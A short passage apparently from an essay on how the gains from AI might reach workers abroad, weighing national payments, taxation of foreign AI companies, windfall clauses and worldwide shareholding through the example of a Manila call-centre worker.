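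A national payment would not help a call-centre worker in Manila whose customers had switched to an American company's AI. The Philippine government could tax the company's sales in the Philippines, but it would struggle to tax its profits elsewhere. A windfall clause could help that worker if the company kept its promise, and so could worldwide shareholding if somebody bought the shares.
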